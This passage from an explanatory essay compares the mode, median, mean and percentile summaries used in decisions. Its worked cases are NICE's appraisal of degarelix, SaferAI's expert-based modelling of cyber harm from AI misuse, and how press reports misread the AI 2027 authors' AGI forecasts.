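- **Histogram:** the expert places 20 crosses on a chart to show which shares she thinks most likely.
- **Hybrid:** she gives her lowest, highest and most likely values, and then a probability for each of four intervals between them.

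The researchers fitted a beta curve to each answer. They combined the six experts' curves twice, once with equal weights and once with weights based on how well each expert answered a question with a known answer.

| Distribution for the missing share | Mean share | Cost per QALY | EVPI per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 0.50 | £134,400 | £35.48 |
| Histogram, equal weights | 0.10 | £174,200 | £6.35 |
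| Histogram, accuracy weights | 0.09 | £175,500 | £4.93 |
| Hybrid, equal weights | 0.14 | £162,600 | £9.27 |
| Hybrid, accuracy weights | 0.19 | £170,100 | £7.57 |

All the results are at least four times the £30,000 limit, so neither the method nor the weighting affected the decision. Using the mean, median, mode or an extreme percentile for the missing share would also have led to refusal. If expected costs and QALYs change linearly with the share, the published figures imply roughly £185,000 per QALY when no patient with the complication becomes paraplegic and £95,000 when all of them do.

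This is fortunate, because the experts disagreed widely. Two gave distributions centred near 0 and another gave one centred near 1. The combined means also look too low. In an equally weighted average, the expert near 1 has a weight of one-sixth and should alone contribute about 0.15, but the combined mean reported for the histogram method is only 0.10.

The experts' answers lowered the EVPI, the value of resolving all the model's uncertainty, by 74–86%. For 10,000 patients, it fell from about £355,000 to between £49,000 and £93,000, which would not pay for much research. The answers made high shares, which favour degarelix, seem less likely, so refusing the drug was less likely to be a mistake. The size of the fall depends partly on the starting point, since almost any informed answer is narrower than a distribution that treats every share as equally likely. If the experts were overconfident,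 the true fall is smaller.

The elicitation method would have mattered if the drug had been much cheaper. Degarelix gained about 0.008 QALYs per patient, which justifies an extra cost of only £240 at the £30,000 limit. With equal weights, the extra cost was about £1,400 by the histogram method and £1,300 by the hybrid method. If the manufacturer had cut the price by £1,100 per patient, the NHS would have refused the drug under the histogram method, at an extra cost of about £300, and funded it under the hybrid method, at about £200. With a result that close to the limit, using the median share instead of the mean could also have changed the decision.

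Other inputs mattered more than the share. Lu, Peters and colleagues (2011) built the model for *Cost-effectiveness analysis of degarelix for advanced hormone-dependent prostate cancer*. They found that it was most sensitive to the rate of serious adverse events with triptorelin, and that survival and the price of degarelix also affected the results. NICE later appraised degarelix using evidence from its manufacturer and proposed to recommend it.

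### When funding is hard to reverse

Claxton's rule assumes that a health service can reverse a decision when better evidence arrives. Funding a treatment can make this difficult, because it may require equipment that nobody can resell and because some trials become impossible once every patient can get the treatment. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) accept this point in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*. They conclude that passing the limit on average is necessary for approval but not sufficient, and that the NHS should sometimes restrict even a cost-effective treatment to patients in a research study.

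Suppose the drug from the first table would treat 1,000 patients a year for ten years, and a one-year study costing £5 million would show how well it works. The next table shows the expected net benefit, in millions of pounds, of three policies, first with no lasting costs and then with £20 million of equipment that has no other use. It ignores the few patients who would get the drug in the study.

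| Policy | No lasting costs | £20 million of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Fund now, no study | 60 | 40 |
| Fund now and run the study | 82 | 62 |
| Study first, fund only if the drug works well | 76 | 66 |

If funding the drug has no lasting costs, the NHS should fund it and study it at the same time. If funding would make the study impossible, the NHS should wait, because waiting has the higher expected net benefit (76 against 60). If it would have to buy the equipment, it should wait even if it could fund and study the drug together, since waiting avoids a 50% chance of wasting £20 million. In each case the best policy is still the one with the highest expected net benefit, but the comparison has to include waiting as well as funding now and never funding.

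The middle policy also requires the NHS to make sure that the study takes place and to stop paying if the results are unfavourable. Claxton and colleagues report that NICE had no credible way to enforce the research requirement, since withdrawing a treatment merely because the promised study had not happened did not seem ethical. They also point out that a lower price can make immediate approval worthwhile. That price is always below the one at which the treatment is just cost-effective on average.

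NICE can now recommend a medicine for up to five years of "managed access", paid for from a separate fund, while researchers collect evidence. It reserves this for medicines that it cannot yet recommend outright but that could plausibly prove cost-effective. Claxton and colleagues would go further and sometimes delay approval of treatments whose mean estimated cost-effectiveness already meets the threshold.

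### When the payer dislikes risk

Expected net benefit treats a £6,000 loss as cancelling a £6,000 gain, but a payer might care more about avoiding the loss. The usual answer for a large health service is that good and bad surprises average out across many treatments. The drug in the first table has an even chance of producing a net loss. If the NHS funded 100 such drugs with independent outcomes, each for the same number of patients, the average net benefit per patient would still have an expected value of £6,000, but its standard deviation would fall from £12,000 to £1,200, and an overall loss would be extremely unlikely.

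This answer is weaker when one treatment takes up a large part of the budget, or when many estimates share a mistaken assumption. A cautious payer could then approve a drug only if its expected net benefit exceeds the expected loss from approving it wrongly. At £12,000 the drug would still pass, because its expected net benefit is £6,000 and the expected loss is £3,000. At £16,000, or about £26,700 per QALY, the payer would refuse it, because the expected net benefit falls to £2,000 and the expected loss rises to £5,000.

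NICE considers uncertainty as well as the mean, but doesn't use a formula like this. Its committees are normally more cautious when the evidence is less certain, and they want greater certainty about treatments that would have a large effect on NHS resources. They can accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, for children and for complex new technologies, where good evidence is especially hard to produce.

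## Cyber risk from AI: expert best guesses against a damage limit

NICE can ask companies for expected costs and expected QALYs because health economists have a standard way to calculate them, but analysts of AI risk have no comparable standard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no agreement on what those methods are.

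In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a detailed method and applied it to cyberattacks by people who use AI. The method turns experts' best guesses and ranges into a probability distribution for annual damage in dollars, which a regulator or developer could compare with a limit.

### From an expert's answers to annual harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a specific scenario, such as criminals who lock small companies' data and demand a ransom. They split the harm into four factors:

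annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is a chain of steps, and the attack fails if any step fails. The rest of the method goes as follows:

1. Analysts estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They use incident reports and surveys, and an outside expert reviews the result.
2. They choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to indicate how capable an AI system is.
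3. For each factor and each of about five levels of benchmark performance, experts state the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess. They also say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies within their range. They discuss the answers as a group and then revise them.
4. Analysts fit a curve to each expert's answers. For a probability they use a beta curve between 0 and 1. For a number of attacks or a sum of money they use a PERT curve, which is a beta curve stretched between a lowest and a highest possible value.
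5. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the results form the distribution of annual harm.

The analysts treat the best guess as the mode, which fits the most common reply in Kröger and Pierrot's experiment.

In the ransom scenario without AI, the analysts put the cost of recovering from an attack at $0.65 million, a figure they took from a survey average. Costs vary widely between attacks, but the expert's curve describes only the uncertainty about the average. Its most likely value is $0.65 million, its 5th percentile is $0.3 million and its 95th is $1.5 million. A PERT curve with that mode and those percentiles has a mean of about $0.83 million, which is higher than the most likely value.

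Letting experts choose their own range and then rate their confidence in it is supposed to reduce overconfidence. Nine cybersecurity experts used this procedure in the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts' ranges hardly reflected how unusual their answers were. When a distribution is skewed toward high values, a range that is too narrow also makes the mean too low.

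### A best guess of $0.2 billion and a limit of $1 billion

Suppose a PERT curve for the annual harm from one kind of attack runs from $0.1 billion to $5.7 billion, with a mode of $0.2 billion. In billions of dollars, its mean is

mean = (low + 4 × mode + high) ÷ 6 = (0.1 + 4 × 0.2 + 5.7) ÷ 6 = 1.1.

| Summary | Value | Against a limit of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | $0.2 billion | Below |
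| Median | $0.9 billion | Below |
| Mean | $1.1 billion | Above |

The chance that harm exceeds $1 billion is about 45%. A regulator who reads only the expert's best guess sees a figure one-fifth of the limit.

The upper bound of $5.7 billion contributes $0.95 billion (5.7 ÷ 6) of the $1.1 billion mean. If the upper bound were $5 billion, the mean would be $0.98 billion and the activity would pass. Few experts could say which upper bound is better.

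The formula is exact here because it is part of the definition of a PERT curve. The large errors Keefer and Bodily reported came from applying it to curves of other shapes. In SaferAI's version, an analyst could mistake the expert's stated range for the ends of the curve. An expert whose beliefs match this curve would give a 90% confidence range of about $0.17 billion to $2.7 billion, if she splits the remaining 10% evenly between the two sides. The fitting software then has to place the ends of the curve further out, at $0.1 billion and $5.7 billion. An analyst who put her stated range into the formula would get a mean of only $0.61 billion, well below the limit.

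Her stated confidence matters for the same reason. If she gave the same range with only 80% confidence, she would leave more probability above $2.7 billion, and the mean would be higher.

### Which summaries SaferAI publishes

The cyber study covers nine scenarios. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one, ransom attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists. They also ran the model on the ransom scenario for comparison.

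For every scenario, Murray and colleagues publish the ratio of mean annual harm with AI to mean annual harm without it. Bars around the ratio show the 25th to 75th percentiles of the distribution, and separate plots show the whole curve. They do this for the best AI of October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in the two benchmarks they use. With the October 2025 systems, the ratio was above 1 in seven of the nine scenarios.

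For the ransom scenario they also give a table of dollar amounts, based on the language model's answers:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The 95th percentile is about 17 times the mode in the first row and 15 times in the second. The table doesn't give means, but they can be roughly estimated from the percentiles. A lognormal distribution with the first row's 5th and 95th percentiles has a median of $124 million and a mean of about $450 million, more than four times the published mode. If the limit were $200 million, the mode would be under it and the mean would be over it.

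The mode of that lognormal curve is $9 million, far below the published $103 million. The researchers may have located the peak on a logarithmic scale. Changing the scale moves a distribution's mode but not its median, and on a logarithmic scale a lognormal curve peaks at its median. Anyone who reports the mode of a very skewed distribution should state the scale.

The human experts' distribution for the ransom scenario was even more lopsided than the language model's, with a mean above the 75th percentile. On a lognormal curve, this requires a mean at least 2.5 times the median. The human experts also expected AI to cause a much larger increase in harm, in some cases over ten times as large. The two sets of probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the language model's estimates for numbers of attacks and sums of money were up to 70% lower. The human experts' distributions also had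 heavier tails when the AI was assumed to be more capable, while the language model's showed no such pattern. If the human experts are right, the published means for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

In two scenarios, the mean fell when attackers gained the AI of October 2025, partly because the language model expected clumsy tools to hinder them. The model also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the analysts had used for the world without AI, which lowered the mean further. The PERT formula shows how large this second effect can be. Suppose harm without AI follows the earlier curve, with a mode of $0.2 billion and a mean of $1.1 billion. An estimator then raises the mode to $0.3 billion to allow for AI but lowers the maximum to $2 billion. The mean falls to (0.1 + 4 × 0.3 + 2) ÷ 6 = $0.55 billion, so AI appears to halve the harm even though the estimator's best guess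 rose by 50%.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Multiplying best guesses

Before running any simulation, the analysts calculated the harm from ransom attacks without AI by multiplying their best guesses:

10 attackers × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

An "attacker" here is a group of about ten people. The study calls its calculation a simple multiplication, and elsewhere describes multiplying modes as statistically unsound, because the product generally isn't the mode, median or mean of the total. If the factors are independent, the mean of the total is the product of their means. The next table uses invented PERT curves to show how far the product of the modes can be from the product of the means.

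| Factor | Low | Mode | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5 | 10 | 75 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 100 | 200 | 1,500 | 400 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $3.8 million | $1 million |
| **Product** | | **$50 million** | | **$400 million** |

Three of the factors are modestly skewed, each with a mean twice its mode, but together they make the mean harm eight times the product of the best guesses. With a damage limit of $100 million, multiplying the best guesses gives $50 million, while multiplying the means gives $400 million. Splitting a factor into more parts can widen the gap, because each additional part with this skew doubles the ratio between the two results.

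Multiplying best guesses can also overstate the result. An expert may think a step will probably succeed but see many ways it could go badly, so her mode is above her mean. If an attack has five steps, each with a mode of 80% and a mean of 70%, the modes multiply to 33% and the means to 17%.

Something like this happened in the ransom scenario. With the AI of October 2025, the published modes for the individual steps multiply to about 11%, or 3.7% including the last step, extracting payment. The simulated distribution for the whole chain peaks at 1.6%. Multiplying the modes of all the factors, as was done for the $102 million figure, gives around $260 million, two and a half times the simulated mode but probably below the mean. The high success rate and the low counts and damages partly cancel out. An analyst can't rely on this, and no fixed correction would turn a product of best guesses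 into a mean.

Some inputs were uncertain because their sources didn't specify whether they were means or medians. One survey reported an "average" ransom payment of $106,000 for companies of the relevant size. An earlier edition reported a mean ransom demand of $1.7 million and a median demand of $0.33 million. The analysts took the $106,000 to be a median and multiplied it by the ratio of the mean demand to the median demand, which gave a mean payment of $550,000. If the $106,000 was already a mean, their figure is five times too high. The effect on total harm is smaller, about 16%, because they assume that only 30% of victims pay and that recovery costs much more than the ransom.

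### When the factors move together

The product of the means is correct only if the factors are uncorrelated. For two factors X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when high values of X tend to come with high values of Y, and negative when they tend to come with low ones.

Suppose the number of attackers in the last table is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The means are still 20 and 5%, and the other two factors stay at their means.

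| How attackers and success are related | Mean annual harm |
|---|---|
| Many attackers when success is likely | $520 million |
| Unrelated | $400 million |
| Many attackers when success is unlikely | $280 million |

All three cases have the same distribution for each factor, so an analyst can't distinguish them using the experts' answers about single factors. With a limit of $450 million, only the first case fails.

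In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure this relationship, although they expect more people to attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed. Leaving it out makes the mean too low. But the models also leave out most of defenders' responses. If a wave of attacks led companies to improve their security, the chance of success would fall as the number of attackers rose, and omitting this would make the mean too high. The first effect seems likely to be stronger at first, since the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

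Drawing one expert at a time does capture another kind of dependence, between experts' estimates of the number of attacks and of the damage per attack. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks a year at $1 million each, and a second expects 100 at $10 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. A simulation that picked an expert separately for the number and the damage would average only 55 × $5.5 million = $303 million, because it would often pair one expert's high answer with the other's low one. If one expert instead expected 100 attacks at $1 million each and the other 10 at $10 million each, both would put the total at $100 million, but mixing their answers would still give an average of $303 million. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids totals that no expert believes, whatever weight each expert gets.

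The method could represent a shared cause within one expert's answers, such as attackers' skill, by adding it to the model as a factor that affects several steps. SaferAI left such factors out of the cyber models for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues note that models of this type, called Bayesian networks, can represent links between factors that simpler cyber-risk models often treat as independent. However, Bayesian networks require experts to supply many more numbers.

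### Limits on expected harm and limits with a stated confidence

The regulator also has to decide what the limit applies to. Anterola, Ball and colleagues propose expected annual harm in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, both with and without AI, and take the difference. They then add up the differences and adjust the total for how openly the developer releases the AI system. This would give regulators a common unit for comparing developers' thresholds, most of which describe what an AI system can do rather than how much harm would follow.

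They use laws in California and New York as a reference point, which define a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion. They warn that California's figure applies to a single incident, so it isn't directly comparable with an annual total. They put the annual cost of cyberattacks without AI at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that cost by 0.15%, the added harm would be $0.75 billion using the central figure and $1.5 billion using the top of the interval. Comparing expected harm with a limit requires the mean of the baseline cost, and a mean above about $670 billion would push the added harm above $1 billion.

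A regulator could instead require a stated confidence that harm stays below some figure. SaferAI designed its method to support claims of this kind, and Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer a probability of exceeding a given amount to an expected amount. The two forms of limit can disagree in either direction, even when both use $1 billion:

| Annual harm | Mean | Chance above $1 billion | Expected harm at most $1 billion | 95% confidence of at most $1 billion |
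|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $0.2 billion, 10% chance of $5 billion | $0.68 billion | 10% | Pass | Fail |
| 97% chance of $0.2 billion, 3% chance of $50 billion | $1.69 billion | 3% | Fail | Pass |

The confidence test has the same weakness that Nevada identified in EPA's median. The second distribution would still pass if the $50 billion were $500 billion.

Confidence limits are also hard to apply one scenario at a time. If ten independent scenarios each had a 3% chance of causing more than $1 billion of harm, each would pass, but there would be a 26% chance that at least one exceeded that amount. Expected harms can be added, so expected harm is the better basis for a regulator concerned with total damage across many scenarios, if the estimate of the tail is credible. But the confidence limit needs only one percentile, so it depends less on guesses about the worst cases.

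The rule must also specify whether the confidence applies to average annual harm or to harm in a single year. SaferAI's distribution describes uncertainty about the average. Suppose everyone knows that an attack causing $20 billion in damage has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, and that no other harm is possible. Expected harm is then $0.4 billion a year, and an analyst can be 100% confident that it is below $1 billion. But the same activity would fail a rule that required 99% confidence that harm in any one year will be below $1 billion, because there is a 2% chance of exceeding that limit.

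### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are rare but large enough to supply much of the mean. SaferAI's researchers warn that their method probably underestimates total risk in such cases. Experts are supposed to allow for extreme events when they estimate an average, but Murray and colleagues point out that this is hard by intuition. They consider damage per attack especially likely to have a fat tail.

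The choice of curve adds to the problem. SaferAI chose beta and PERT curves partly because their fixed ends rule out impossible values, but a fixed upper end also rules out any disaster beyond it. The PERT curve with a mean of $1.1 billion gives no chance of harm above $5.7 billion. Its worst 5% of outcomes, those above $2.7 billion, average about $3.2 billion.

Suppose the curve stays the same up to $2.7 billion but has a fat tail beyond that point. The mean then depends on how quickly the chance of exceeding a given level falls each time that level doubles:

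| Upper tail | Average of the worst 5% | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| PERT curve | $3.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Chance falls by a factor of 2.8 with each doubling | $8.2 billion | $1.35 billion |
| Chance falls by a factor of 2.3 with each doubling | $16 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Chance falls by a factor of 2 or less | No finite average | No finite mean |

The expert's answers fit every row equally well.

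Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tail risks separately. One way would be to also ask experts how likely an exceptional attack is in a given year and how much damage it would do on average. Suppose ordinary harm follows a PERT curve from $0.1 billion to $2.7 billion, with a mode of $0.2 billion and therefore a mean of $0.6 billion. If experts also see a 1% annual chance of an attack costing $50 billion, the mean rises by $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, which is over the limit, while the median and the 95th percentile hardly change.

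People are poor at judging 1% chances too, so the separate estimate could easily be wrong. But it lets experts debate the disputed assumption directly instead of leaving it to the upper end of a fitted curve. In this example, they can debate whether the annual chance of the $50 billion attack is above 0.8%, because expected harm exceeds $1 billion only if it is.

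## The AI 2027 forecasts: most likely year, median year and full distribution

People who ask about advanced AI often want a date. The most likely year usually comes before the median year, so giving the most likely year makes the danger look closer. In the cyber examples, giving the most likely value instead of the mean made the danger look smaller.

The best-known example is the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes how AI systems might take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

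When the team began its first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, 2027 was lead author Kokotajlo's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The team now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, so he thought AGI was less than 50% likely to arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland's median was 2031. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

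### How the press compared different summaries

Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. The confusion returned with the release of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which reported that improved modelling had made the median date for full coding automation roughly three to five years later. Newspapers then reported that a leading expert had delayed his forecast of doom.

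AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists the errors in articles by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and others. Several compared the old most likely year with a date on the new model's website that was not a most likely year. The website calculated that date from Lifland's estimates, but the articles presented it as Kokotajlo's view.

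The next table shows each change separately. Kokotajlo's 2026 figure for the most likely year comes from a chart that the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Where a forecaster named only a year, the table counts from the middle of that year.

| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
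| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | Start of 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old most likely year against Lifland's new median | 2027 | Start of 2035 | 7.5 years |

The last row compares one person's forecast with another's, using a different summary for each, much as the articles did. Both authors expected AGI later than before, but by much less than that comparison suggests.

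### Why median inputs may not give the median date

The date on the website was also not quite a median. The model has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast AI systems are improving, and each has its own distribution. One way to get a date is to set every input to its median and run the model once. Another is to run the model thousands of times, drawing new random inputs from their distributions each time, and take the median of the resulting dates. AI Futures Project warns that the two methods sometimes give significantly different answers.

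They agree if only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction. With several uncertain inputs they can separate. Suppose AI must first automate coding and then the rest of AI research, and each stage is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years, independently of the other. With both stages at their median of 2 years, the total is 4 years. But the nine equally likely combinations give totals of

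2, 3, 3, 4, **7**, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years,

and their median is 7. The single run is too early because a delay in either stage is enough to make the total long.

The error can also go the other way. If the two durations belonged to alternative routes to AGI, and AGI arrived by the faster one, the single run would give 2 years, but the median of the nine combinations would be 1 year because only one route needs to be fast.

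A simplified model that the team published in August 2026 shows what a run at median inputs looks like. It predicts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the factor was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that the milestone required a factor of 20. The time remaining was then

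5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. His median for the same milestone was November 2027, six months earlier. The use of median inputs doesn't explain the whole gap, since the simple model keeps the doubling time constant while the full one lets progress accelerate.

A forecaster's own median can differ from the median of the model's simulations. In January 2026, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while his median for AGI was about 1.5 years earlier because he thought the model left out ways AI would speed up hardware research and the wider economy. To report how someone's forecast has changed, a newspaper therefore has to compare figures for the same person and milestone, using the same summary statistic and the same source, whether that is the model or the person's own judgment.

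### The latest forecasts

The team's forecasts have moved earlier since the press reports, and they now cover two milestones later than Automated Coder. One is Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The other is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the team's name for AGI.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

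The largest recent change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even under the distribution based on Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the team's, the chance of a multiplier that high by November had been less than 4%.

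All of the AI 2027 authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If that range reflects differences between them, some of their medians for TED-AI fall before the end of 2027 and others after it.

These probabilities assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The original *Timelines Forecast* by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) also excluded slowdowns, large catastrophes and serious supply disruptions. Anyone using such a forecast to make a decision has to account for those possibilities. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it until 2028 or later, the overall chance of it arriving before 2028 is 0.7 × 50% = 35%.

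Other writers think the team has moved too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the speed of AI research, which doesn't show how quickly an AI that excels at research would match experts in every other field. That step might require data that is slow to collect. This is a good reason to be less sure about TED-AI than about the Superhuman AI Researcher. Tadepalli also argues that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, which would weaken the case for both milestones.

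### A protective measure for one presidential term

Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 is now out of date, but it shows clearly how the choice of summary affects a decision. It concerns TED-AI, and Forethought gives these figures:

- The most likely year is 2028, with only a 27% chance that TED-AI arrives by then.
- The median year is 2030.
- The 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.
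- The chance of arrival is 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still.

Suppose the US government can create an emergency office to oversee AI companies. It must either run the office for the rest of the current term, which ends in January 2029, or not create it at all. The office prevents a loss of $100 billion if TED-AI arrives during the term, and achieves nothing if TED-AI arrives later or never. Assume the office can start work at once and succeeds completely.

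The office prevents an expected loss of 0.28 × $100 billion = $28 billion, so it is worth creating if it costs less. The next table also gives the arrival date that matches each cost-loss ratio under the percentile rule for deadlines.

| Cost-loss ratio | Matching percentile | Right answer | Using the mode (2028) | Using the median (2030) | Expected loss from using the mode | Expected loss from using the median |
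|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2027 | Create it | Create it | Do nothing | None | $18 billion |
| 0.25 | 2028 | Create it | Create it | Do nothing | None | $3 billion |
| 0.3 | 2029 | Do nothing | Create it | Do nothing | $2 billion | None |
| 0.5 | 2030 | Do nothing | Create it | Do nothing | $22 billion | None |

The most likely year falls within the term, so a government that used it would create the office at any price. If the government used the median year instead, it would never create the office, even for a few million dollars, because the median falls after the term. The right decision is to create the office at $10 billion but not at $50 billion, and neither year changes with the price.

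Another problem with the most likely date is that it depends on how the calendar is divided. The most likely year, 2028, falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, at 35% compared with 28% for the current term. This is partly because only about three years of the current term remained when Kokotajlo made the forecast. A government would therefore create the office if it planned for the most likely year, but not if it planned for the most likely term.

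If the office had to run until January 2033, there would be a 63% chance that TED-AI arrived in time. The mode and the median both fall before that date, so a decision based on either would be to create the office. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.7, that would be a waste of money because the probability is below 70%. Conversely, a training programme might help only if TED-AI arrives after January 2033. It would look pointless judged by the mode or the median, although there is a 37% chance that it would be useful.

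The November forecasts change the answer at a ratio of 0.3. If nobody slows development, even the least confident author's forecast now implies at least a 35% chance of TED-AI in the current term, because the term runs for another year after 2027. The office would therefore be worth creating at $30 billion.

### Why the mean date is unreliable

The team and Ord are right not to use the mean date. The next table gives three authors' forecasts for Automated Coder from Lifland and colleagues' August update. The last column gives the mean, estimated with Swanson's formula.

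| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Approximate mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 2028 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 2034 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 2041 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are five months apart at the 10th percentile and about two years apart at the median, but about 13 years apart at the mean. Almost all of the gap between the means comes from Lifland's late dates. Someone who planned around Lifland's mean, 2041, would see no urgency, although Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive by June 2027.

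The means are also rough guesses. Lifland puts a 10% probability on dates after October 2070. If the average of those dates were a century later, his mean would be ten years later, even though his probabilities for the next few decades would be the same.

If an expert thinks the event might never happen, the mean doesn't exist at all, and attempts to repair it can be misleading. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to "never" and the other 90% of her distribution has an average date of 2032. An analyst who needs a number might enter a late year in place of "never":

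| Year entered for "never" | Mean date |
|---|---|
| 2100 | 2039 |
| 3000 | 2129 |
| 9999 | 2829 |

The analyst could instead leave out "never" and report 2032, the average date if the event happens. But an expert certain that the event would happen could have the same average, and a protective measure would be worth more under her forecast.

Deciding on protection doesn't require a mean date. In the presidential-term example, "never" and 2060 have the same consequence, since either way the government has paid for an office that prevents nothing. The average payoff is therefore finite and easy to calculate, however late some of the dates are.

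### Planning on the whole distribution

Ord argues in a Forethought essay that people should stop debating whether AGI will come soon or late and adopt what he calls broad timelines. Informed people still disagree, and nobody has a strong reason to think they see more clearly than the rest. Many of them also have wide distributions, including Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI early. Ord's own distribution is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Its median is 2038, and its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from the time of writing.

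Ord thinks a single number misleads even when it is the median. In early 2026, "4 years" was an accurate median for Kokotajlo, but most listeners would have taken it to mean between 3 and 5 years. Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord also suspects that some people who seem to disagree do not. One person stresses that AI could transform the world in a few years, another that it will more likely take 10 or 20, and both statements are true of Ord's distribution.

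A government shouldn't treat the uncertainty as permission to choose whichever date it prefers. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because that may not happen until the AI arrives, when only crude responses will be possible.

Ord therefore recommends a mixture of work. Governments and universities should do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. His example is a book that needs five years to have an effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

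That calculation depends heavily on whose distribution is used. With Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the book would keep only about half its value, so it would have to be twice as good as a project that needed the same resources but produced its benefits immediately. After the November update, the chance that TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2027 is 35–65%. A five-year project would keep an even smaller share of its value, so it would have to be at least 1.5 to 3 times as good as the immediate one. Some projects would still be good enough, since, as Ord notes, a person's best option is often several times better than the next best.

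### Giving early dates extra weight

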